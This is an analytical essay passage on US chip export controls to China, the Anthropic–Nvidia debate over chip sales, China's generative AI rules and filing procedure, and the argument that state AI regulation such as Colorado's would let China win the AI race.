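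The appeals court decided whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, not whether it may use AI to analyse bulk data on Americans. Anthropic's refusal cannot settle that question either, because Amodei promised to help the department move smoothly to another provider. If that provider accepted "any lawful use", Americans would have only the protection that the law gives them. Closing the gap Amodei described would take an act of Congress, and he noted that members of both parties there already oppose the warrantless purchase of such records.

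## Export controls on chips and surveillance technology

When Amodei refused to help the Pentagon with mass surveillance of Americans, he also cited his company's lobbying for strong chip export controls. Export controls are government limits on selling specified goods, software or know-how to named countries or firms. American law can restrict sales to China even though American courts and voters cannot restrain the Chinese government.

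The supply argument, "Do not equip China", rests on the claims that the Chinese state would use the technology for repression or war, that sales significantly increase what it can do, and that controls can stop those sales. The right kind of control depends on which danger a speaker has in mind. If the danger is repression, the buyer matters most. A police bureau can do harm with ordinary cameras and servers, so controls should cover everything sold to it. If the danger is military power or frontier AI, the power of the chip matters more, because almost any Chinese buyer might pass on what it makes with the chip. The United States has used both kinds of control, and since 2019 its emphasis has moved from the buyer to the chip.

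### The official reasons, from Xinjiang to frontier AI

On 9 October 2019 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American goods to anyone on the list. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers the Xinjiang police authority, 18 of its local bureaus, a police college and eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face recognition developers Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu. BIS linked them all to "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

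BIS gave no military reason for adding the 28 Chinese entities to its Entity List. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations*, thought this was the first time BIS had used the list against companies over human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under its control. The licence requirement applied to every item covered by American export rules, however ordinary, and officials would presume refusal for nearly all of them. A listing is also hard to reverse, because a committee drawn from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

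Three years later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful chips, and computers containing them, to anyone in China. The rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. BIS said it no longer relied on judging each buyer because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, so a seller often cannot tell which customers work for the army.

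Most of the reasons BIS gave for the 2022 rule concerned war, including nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and faster military decisions. BIS also wrote that China was using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights", and its licensing policy included human rights among the American interests that officials should protect when refusing an application. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* describes the approach as a "chokepoint" strategy, aimed at four parts of the chip industry where the United States and its allies were well ahead.

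In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. Its reasons still included human rights violations "such as through mass surveillance", listed after military uses, weapons of mass destruction and cyber operations, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector*. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

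The next major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), relaxed the controls. BIS justified it by the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and did not mention human rights. In November 2026, BIS tightened the controls again to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers as better weapons, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation, all of which threaten the United States. It does not list the repression of people in China.

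Members of Congress now talk about the controls in much the same way. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that makes the leading AI chips. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

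The change of government explains part of this shift, but the human rights argument for controls also fits badly with a policy of selling some chips. A government that wants to keep a lead over a rival can sell it older chips as long as it keeps more and better ones at home. But police in Xinjiang who get a useful system can do the same harm with it however many chips American companies have.

### Selling, stopping and selling again

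Washington changed its mind about Nvidia's sales to China several times in under two years:

- April 2025: The Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit within the American limits for China.
- July 2025: It let the sales resume, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes.
- December 2025: Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. He had met President Xi Jinping that October, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
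- January 2026: BIS began to judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal.
- November 2026: Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The conditions in the January rule mostly protect the American lead. An exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. For each chip model, the computing power it ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are exported.

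Other conditions in the 2026 rule bar military users and anyone on the Entity List from using the chips, including remotely. The 2019 human rights decision therefore still has some effect on chip sales, although it is not among the rule's stated reasons.

BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but would normally be refused one for its own data centre in Malaysia. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that BIS had confirmed, after questions from exporters, that chips for Chinese-headquartered firms still needed a licence anywhere in the world.

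The remaining gap in the controls was that Chinese companies could use chips they could not buy by renting them from foreign data centres. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. BIS then issued the November rule, which requires exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre that they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies a "significant" amount of computing power.

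Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a score based on how fast a chip calculates. The January rule admits chips that score up to 21,000, so about 570 chips just under that ceiling would reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion.

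BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that selects what people see on shopping sites and social media, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". An agency concerned mainly with repression might have hesitated to exempt them, since the same software can be used to hide posts from Chinese users.

### Why both sides cite China

Anthropic argues for withholding advanced chips from China. Its 2026 policy paper describes two possible futures for 2028, one in which America has secured its lead in computing power and one in which authoritarian governments set the rules for AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China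 Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports. The comparison exaggerates, because chips also have many harmless uses, but his underlying point is that a few goods could give a dangerous government something it cannot make for itself.

Amodei had also warned about the dangers of an AI race, and an interviewer from the newsletter ChinaTalk asked how that fitted with his support for export controls. He answered that the two positions were not really opposed, and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. On this view, controls make a race less dangerous by keeping one side well ahead. The supply argument therefore depends on part of the race argument, that the American lead is worth protecting.

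Nvidia and David Sacks also want America to stay ahead of China, but draw the opposite conclusion about chip sales. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate committee, Huang (2026) called winning the AI competition "imperative" and argued that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology". Sacks argues that a China without American chips has a reason to build its own. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would then gain customers at home and could later sell abroad.

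The two sides disagree mainly about what holds Chinese chipmakers back.

| | Withhold the chips | Sell the chips |
|---|---|---|
| What China does if it can buy | Trains stronger models that its police and army can use | Stays dependent on American hardware |
| What China does if it cannot | Falls behind, because its factories cannot make enough | Builds its own industry and then exports |
| What holds Chinese chipmakers back | The machines needed to make advanced chips | A shortage of customers |
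| Evidence that would count against this side | Chinese companies quickly replace the lost chips | Chinese companies stay far behind even in a protected market |

Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia profits from selling chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them. Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), even though Anthropic campaigns against its sales to China. In July 2026, critics said that a ban on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) would shield companies like Anthropic. Amodei replied that this had "never been my goal". He opposed such a ban but called for tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

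The government has adopted parts of both sides' positions. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November restrictions and also promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology." ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Nvidia has also shifted its position. Days before Huang testified, it said it would require companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations, and would support congressional efforts to limit chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

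### Does face recognition need the restricted chips?

Most face recognition does not need export-controlled chips. A face-matching system turns each photograph into a short list of numbers that describes the face, compares it with the stored lists of known people, and reports the closest match. If each list has 512 numbers, a common size, and the police database holds 30 million people, as in the Heilongjiang system of 2018, one search takes about 15 billion multiplications. An ordinary graphics card can do trillions in a second.

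Chinese police signed the thousands of face recognition contracts in the *AI-tocracy* study between 2013 and 2019, before the US chip rule of 2022. That rule also left less powerful chips largely unrestricted, because BIS placed them under anti-terrorism controls, which require licences for countries such as Iran and North Korea but not for China. A year later, BIS exempted certain consumer chips as well, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In Xinjiang, most of the rules that flagged people for investigation were simple enough to need very little computing power.

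The supply argument is stronger for newer tools. Chinese agencies have begun to use large language models for censorship and policing, and training the best of these takes many advanced chips. Analysing live video from thousands of cameras also takes far more computing than searching for one face. But once a company has trained a model, police can often run it on weaker chips by accepting slower results or using a smaller version. The controls might therefore delay the most advanced surveillance tools but leave police able to use the systems whose harms are best documented.

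The Entity List is better suited to ordinary surveillance equipment because it covers ordinary goods. But by Feldstein's account, Hikvision and Dahua still held a large share of the world camera market three years after being added to it.

### Have the controls limited China's computing capacity?

Export controls on chips have probably slowed Chinese AI, but nobody can measure how much computing capacity China would have had without them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and projects that this share will fall to 2%. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has acknowledged that a shortage of chips holds Chinese AI back. His view is significant because he leads one of the companies that the controls are meant to slow.

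The Huawei figure covers only one Chinese company's chips, and developers in China have other sources: they bought some Nvidia chips legally, rented others abroad and obtained more through smugglers. Huang conceded to the Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If each chip and its share of the data centre draw about 1.5 kilowatts, that is roughly a million chips.

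If the estimate is right, the controls failed to stop many chips from getting through. Smuggling on that scale also suggests that the controls had some effect, because few buyers would smuggle chips if they could get enough good ones at home. Smuggled chips are likely to cost more and to come without the manufacturer's support.

Introl, which sells data-centre services, interprets the data as showing that the controls widened the gap in computing power between the two countries. The gap could have widened without them. According to ABC News, five large technology companies alone spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and their spending was expected to grow by another 75% in 2026.

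The January rule lets Nvidia sell China up to half as many H200s as American customers have bought. If those American purchases equaled a tenth of Nvidia's total capacity, sales of this one older chip could give China 5% of that capacity, more than the 4% that the analysis credits to Huawei. This supports Anthropic's claim that sales make a difference, at least to the amount of computing power in China. But Chinese companies have released strong models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 despite the shortage, so less computing power does not mean proportionally weaker AI.

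### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The argument that controls help China's chipmakers has become common in the financial press. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, tells investors that the restrictions may be giving Huawei and its rival Cambricon something that subsidies never could. The argument is reasonable as far as demand goes. A Chinese company that cannot count on Nvidia has a strong reason to try a local supplier, and Washington's reversals over the H20 would have given buyers reason to doubt Nvidia's supply.

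Beijing wanted its own chips well before the 2022 controls. BIS noted in that year's rule that China was already spending heavily to make advanced chips for weapons. The United States had also put several Huawei companies on the Entity List in 2019, which gave Huawei a reason to seek Chinese suppliers. The 2022 rule strengthened an existing policy, and part of the growth in Chinese chipmaking would have happened without the rule.

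The same controls also cover manufacturing equipment, which limits how many chips Chinese companies can make. A chipmaker whose factories are already full gains little from extra customers. Huawei's small share suggests that production has been the tighter limit so far, which favours Anthropic's side. But Huawei's output could still grow while its share falls. If Nvidia's capacity tripled while Huawei's share halved, Huawei's capacity would have grown by half.

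The evidence could change quickly. Nvidia has left the Chinese market, and SemiAnalysis expects that the November rule may push Chinese developers to train their models at home. Both should bring Chinese chipmakers more customers. A jump in their output would make Sacks's argument look stronger, though it would not show whether Huawei would have grown more slowly with Nvidia as a competitor. If output does not jump, the shortage of equipment is probably the real obstacle.

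### American technology in Chinese policing

Some critics object that the United States is poorly placed to warn about equipping China's police, because American companies, like European ones, sold surveillance tools in China, some of which ended up in Xinjiang. The 2019 listing makes sense only if the police bureaus and companies it named wanted American goods. BIS also acted late, more than a year after Human Rights Watch first described the Xinjiang data platform.

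Supporters of controls can use this history as evidence that sales matter, since police would not have bought American goods without a use for them. Opponents can point out that China had thousands of its own face recognition companies. American suppliers were probably useful but replaceable, as the international trade in surveillance systems also suggests. Refusing to sell may still be morally right, because a company can decline to take part in repression even if someone else will.

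The history of American equipment in Xinjiang weakens the claim that the world is better off running on American technology. Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* reports that Amodei doubted whether selling American hardware abroad strengthens American influence. On human rights, Xinjiang supports that doubt. The equipment came without the protection of American courts or privacy law, and the United States gained influence only when it was willing to stop the sales.

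The United States has become less willing to restrict exports. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, which would have made it harder for those companies to buy through subsidiaries. Until at least 9 November 2026, subsidiaries that were not themselves listed could again buy ordinary American goods that their listed parents could not.

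## China's own AI rules, cited by both sides

The Chinese government decides which Chinese companies' chatbots the public may use. American opponents of AI regulation often write as if Chinese developers had no regulator, though some cite China's rules as a warning about where American laws could lead. Supporters of regulation cite the same rules as proof that a country can regulate AI and still compete.

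China has no single AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. It regulates particular uses of AI through separate regulations and national standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads AI regulation, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*.

### The binding rules since 2022

The first AI rules, in force since March 2022, cover recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. They came after public anger over shopping sites that charged customers different prices and algorithms that exploited delivery workers, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. In a summary by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), companies may not use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices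 and must let people turn off personalised recommendations. The operator of any algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file it with the CAC within ten working days of launch.

Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated or altered text, voices, images and video, took effect in January 2023. They extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer it to the public.

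The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) followed that August. They require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and to keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. They also require providers to guard against discrimination by race, faith, sex, age or health, respect copyright, and get consent to use personal data. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment and a filing.

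Since 1 June 2025, rules from the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security have barred companies from making a face scan the only way to prove identity where another method would do. Companies may not install face recognition in hotel rooms or public changing rooms, and must file with the provincial regulator once they hold face data on 100,000 people. The rules exempt research and algorithm training. Since September 2025, separate rules have required a visible or embedded label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

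The newest measures, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI companions, services that imitate a personality to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and need a parent's consent before offering other companions to children under 14. They must also remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life appears to be in danger. Separate rules that the government issued in spring 2026 require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects.

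### What a chatbot's maker must do before release

The rules are easiest to follow through one example, a general-purpose chatbot from a start-up in Hangzhou. The technical details below come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. The account of the filing procedure comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, when officials were still changing the procedure from month to month.

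1. The company settles who will use the model. The 2023 measures do not apply while it only develops the model or uses it internally. They apply once the public can reach it, including through a programming interface.
2. It screens its training data. It samples each source before and after collecting it, and drops any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It filters everything that remains.
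3. It builds its tests. These include a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse.
4. It adjusts the model until at least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks.
5. It files its algorithm, which is largely a formality, and then applies for the harder filing for large models. For this it submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its data-labelling rules, its keyword list and its test questions.
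6. It opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC. If the testers dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they try again.
7. After approval it publishes the model's name and filing number. It must then label generated content, monitor what users type, and suspend people who repeatedly enter banned material.

The questions in step 3 that the model must not refuse cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore has to make its chatbot answer questions on these subjects in ways the regulator will accept, and cannot simply have it refuse to discuss politics. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that officials' own test questions include many on politically sensitive topics and on President Xi Jinping.

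Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, has written that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan has written that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until the models satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots, since officials tested them before release and could hold them back. Zhang's description fits simpler cases better, such as an app that calls a model someone else has already filed and so only has to register locally.

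### What the rules protect

Of the 31 risks in the standard, eight fall under "socialist core values", a heading that covers subversion and separatism but also pornography, violence and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve concern copyright, trade secrets, privacy, reputation and other commercial or personal rights, and the last two are inaccurate and useless answers in fields such as medicine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated an earlier version, notes that regulators in many countries recognise risks such as bias and leaks of personal data, while the guidance on China's political system and history reflects the country's tightly censored internet.

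Political control is the first priority of China's AI rules, but many of the protections are real. Parents can block particular characters in a child's companion app, and people can cite a rule if a company copies their face. Both aims appear in the same texts. The measures on companion apps prohibit emotional manipulation of users and "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for challenging its account of the past.

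The political controls also affect users abroad. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, asked DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen the same questions in Chinese from accounts located in New York. RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes censorship and propaganda as "baked into" the chatbots.

### Whom the rules do not bind

The 2023 measures govern companies that serve the public. They do not cover a police force that uses a language model to watch social media, or a prison that uses one to judge inmates' moods. The Ministry of Public Security helped issue the measures, so the police are among the regulators. The face recognition rules keep the 2021 privacy law's exception for public security, which police can usually invoke. The privacy law covers state bodies, but it excuses them from telling people about data collection when notice would interfere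 with their duties.

Some of the rules help the police directly. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal with its chatbot must keep the records and report to the authorities. Another article forbids providers from illegally handing over users' conversations, but this does not protect a user when the law requires the report.

Some Chinese scholars want to go further. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published a draft law that would prohibit "large-scale unlawful surveillance", give rights to people affected by AI and limit the state's use of AI, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Because the ban covers only "unlawful" surveillance, it would not apply to surveillance that another law permits. The draft has no official standing, and two articles in state media the same month called a comprehensive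 AI law premature.

### How strictly Beijing enforces them

China's regulators have been strict about content and public release, and more flexible about the rest. In a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, they removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These are the government's own figures, and most concern what users posted, not how companies built their models. Regulators also sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng AI, two apps from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, for labelling violations, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

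China's fines are small. A companion service that ignores an order to fix a violation can be fined at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if it harms somebody's life or health, whereas breaking the EU's ban on social scoring can bring a fine of €35 million. Losing access to the market is a bigger threat to a Chinese company. Regulators can suspend a service or delay its launch, and app stores must check a companion app's paperwork before they list it.

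Approvals have grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 filings by August 2024. By the end of 2025 it had accepted 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, with another 955 apps registered locally, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Nobody outside the CAC can tell whether filing has become easier or more companies are applying, because it publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, although some may keep trying for a long time.

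Beijing has eased several requirements that hindered industry. In August 2024, the head of the CAC promised to cut the cost of filing. The draft companion rules covered all "human-like" AI and required a person to take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version covers only services that have a continuing emotional relationship with users, and it allows other forms of help. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court has said providers of AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that Chinese companies and officials also use the race with America as a reason for lighter rules.

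Local governments have their own reasons to help AI companies. Their cyberspace offices handle the filings, while other departments compete to attract the companies. The Beijing Municipal Government advertised in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (January 2026) that the city had more than 200 registered models, 30% of the national total. Shanghai subsidises AI firms with vouchers for computing power, training data and the use of other companies' models (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026).

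Companies also help write China's AI rules. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek took part in drafting the 2025 standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* describes technology companies in both China and the United States as co-regulators, and argues that a simple contrast between democracy and autocracy hides their influence. The comparison is fair when it comes to drafting rules, but DeepSeek, unlike an American company, cannot challenge its regulator's decisions in an independent court.

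### "Even China regulates"

China's record under these rules supports Sheehan's point that a country can regulate AI without falling behind. Since 2023, officials have been able to test any large public chatbot for as many rounds as they like, and Chinese companies have released strong models throughout that time.

Supporters of regulation are wrong to treat the Chinese rules as a test of the rules they want. American bills on frontier AI are mainly about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. China's list of 31 risks does not explicitly include weapons design, hacking or loss of human control. Chinese officials do discuss such dangers. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and a standards committee has published a 90-page study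 of threats from AI agents. But most of this work so far is guidance and research. China's experience shows how hard it is to make a chatbot politically acceptable, which may be harder or easier than showing that it cannot help a terrorist.

The 2023 measures mostly delay sales to the public, not research, because a Chinese company can train its most powerful model and use it internally without filing under them. A law that required approval before training would take effect much earlier. Even delays to release can hurt a company. Baidu launched Ernie in March 2023 to only about 650 business customers, and in July Fortune (2023) reported that experts thought Baidu and Alibaba were waiting for the final rules before a public release. Baidu opened Ernie to the public at the end of August, nine months after ChatGPT appeared.

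Chinese companies also get benefits in return that a democracy might not want to offer. The measures let the government block foreign chatbots that do not comply, which protects domestic ones from some of their strongest competitors, and the regulator can relax its demands whenever they hurt the industry, without giving public reasons. That flexibility has probably helped China combine heavy rules with fast growth, but it depends on the kind of official discretion that American and European courts are meant to limit.

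### Colorado and the likeness argument

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses China's rules for the opposite purpose in *AI, free speech, and America’s real advantage over China*, an essay published in April 2026. The essay says Beijing wants excellent AI but also wants to control what people may ask and know. It warns that America may be "stupid enough to copy part of it" by passing laws that push developers towards cautious, officially acceptable answers.

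Its main example is a 2024 Colorado law, SB 24-205, which required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment that results from a system's output. They would have had to assess the system's effects, keep records and make disclosures. R Street argues that such duties would lead companies to train models around the government's idea of fairness instead of the truth. A week before the essay appeared, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment right to free speech by pressing developers to make their systems reflect the state's moral views.

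R Street is right about China, where a filing process with compulsory political questions is a clear case of approved answers. It is also right that a government can shape speech without ordering it. A company that fears a lawsuit may remove more than the law requires, much as Chinese companies have to guess what the regulator will accept. The Colorado law gave this worry some basis. It exempted ordinary chatbots only if they had a use policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content. It also allowed AI that widened a pool of applicants to increase diversity, so it took a side on a question that divides Americans.

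The comparison fails on the step from there to Chinese-style control, as the main features of the two systems show.

| | China's generative AI rules | Colorado's 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots and other generative services open to the public | AI that helps to decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing |
| Main duty | Keep answers within political and social limits, without refusing to discuss China's system or history | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination |
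| Government check before release | Yes, with no limit on the number of rounds | None |
| A company's way to resist | Negotiate with the regulator | Sue the state in an independent court |

The Colorado law could have exposed a bank to liability if its software rejected more black applicants than white ones with the same finances, but a chatbot would not have violated it by criticising the governor or affirmative action. The Chinese measures also prohibit discrimination, so R Street could have pointed to a real overlap. That would not have helped its case much, because the United States banned discrimination in hiring decades before China regulated AI.

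Events in Colorado also count against the likeness. Legislators repealed the law on 14 May 2026, before it took effect and about a month after xAI sued, and replaced it with SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the new law as focusing less on the technology and more on the results of decisions that AI helps to make. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, since legislators had already postponed the old law in 2025. In October enforcement was on hold while the case continued, and the attorney general had scheduled a public hearing on the new rules (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

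R Street avoids the contradiction in opinion pieces that call China both unregulated and over-controlled. It treats Beijing's control as a handicap, because a model trained to dodge some subjects becomes less trustworthy on others. But this weakens the essay's warning about competition. If far heavier pressure has not stopped Chinese companies from coming close to American ones, Colorado's lighter pressure is unlikely to end America's lead. The free speech objection is stronger without China, since a judge doesn't need to know anything about Beijing to decide whether a state may influence a model's answers through anti-discrimination law.

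The objection applies to governments of either party, and R Street warns conservatives against building a "right-coded censorship machine". In July 2026 the Trump administration proposed action against state AI laws over ideology and named the Colorado law that legislators had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. A year earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". The government may set conditions as a buyer that it may not set as a regulator, and companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But developers that want government contracts have a reason to adjust their models' answers to suit officials, and xAI complained of the same pressure in Colorado.

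## The claim that regulation would let China win

President Trump has attacked Colorado's anti-discrimination law over ideology and treated it as an obstacle to beating China. He singled it out on 11 December 2025 in an executive order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". In a blunter remark, quoted in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*, he predicted that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race."

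This is the race argument, "Do not let China win", aimed at ordinary laws on matters such as safety tests, disclosure and discrimination. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, opposes it and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". He finds that it needs three premises:

1. A lead lasts. Rivals cannot quickly close a gap that a burst of speed has opened.
2. Rules slow developers substantially, so dropping them would gain enough time to matter.
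3. Speed gained without rules makes the country safer. Being first adds more security than hasty, lightly supervised use of AI takes away.

Abiri argues that a lead in AI does not last, because Chinese developers have come close to American models within months. Whether a lead lasts matters most to proposals for pausing frontier AI. For an ordinary law, the more important questions are how much it slows anyone down and whether the country would be safer without it.

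### The case for a single national standard

The best version of the argument starts with the number of state laws. ASIS International reports that every state considered AI legislation in 2025 and that 38 adopted about 100 measures. A company that sells an AI model nationwide cannot easily build a different version for each state, so it has to satisfy all the laws at once, which can mean following the strictest. Voters in Texas then use a product that legislators in California have shaped. Trump complained in his order about states that regulate beyond their borders.

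Differing state laws burden small firms most, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a firm's size. If ten states' laws each required separate work costing $200,000 a year, the total of $2 million would be 40% of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million a year, but 0.04% of the budget of a developer that spends $5 billion.

Abiri, though he favours regulation, cites research on its costs in banking. It found that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the American industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. Nine in ten small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many dropped mortgage products and credit lines.

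The Chinese government's conduct in Xinjiang also makes it reasonable to fear what it would do with a lead in AI. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces, spying and surveillance. Supporters of the claim can add that regulating too little is easier to correct than regulating too much, because Congress can pass a stricter law next year but cannot restore a lost lead by law.

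Supporters tend to conflate two proposals, a single national standard and a light one. The trouble with having fifty different sets of state rules is a reason for a single standard, but that standard could be strict. Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" one. To justify that, he also needs to claim that the rules themselves, and not only the differences between them, slow American companies down considerably.

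### Do rules slow developers enough to matter?

Differing laws are a serious problem for start-ups but a small one for the much larger companies that build frontier models. Start-ups matter to competition with China because they spread AI through the economy and a few of them grow into leading developers. But legislators can write laws that leave start-ups out. For example, SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, covered only large and expensive models.

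A large developer has more reason to worry about delay, which depends on what a law demands. A company can write a safety plan or run tests while it is still training a model, but waiting for an official's permission delays the launch. Baidu's wait to release Ernie suggests that prior approval can delay a release by about half a year, at least for the first companies to face it. Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models were later approved within weeks, once companies had standardised their paperwork.

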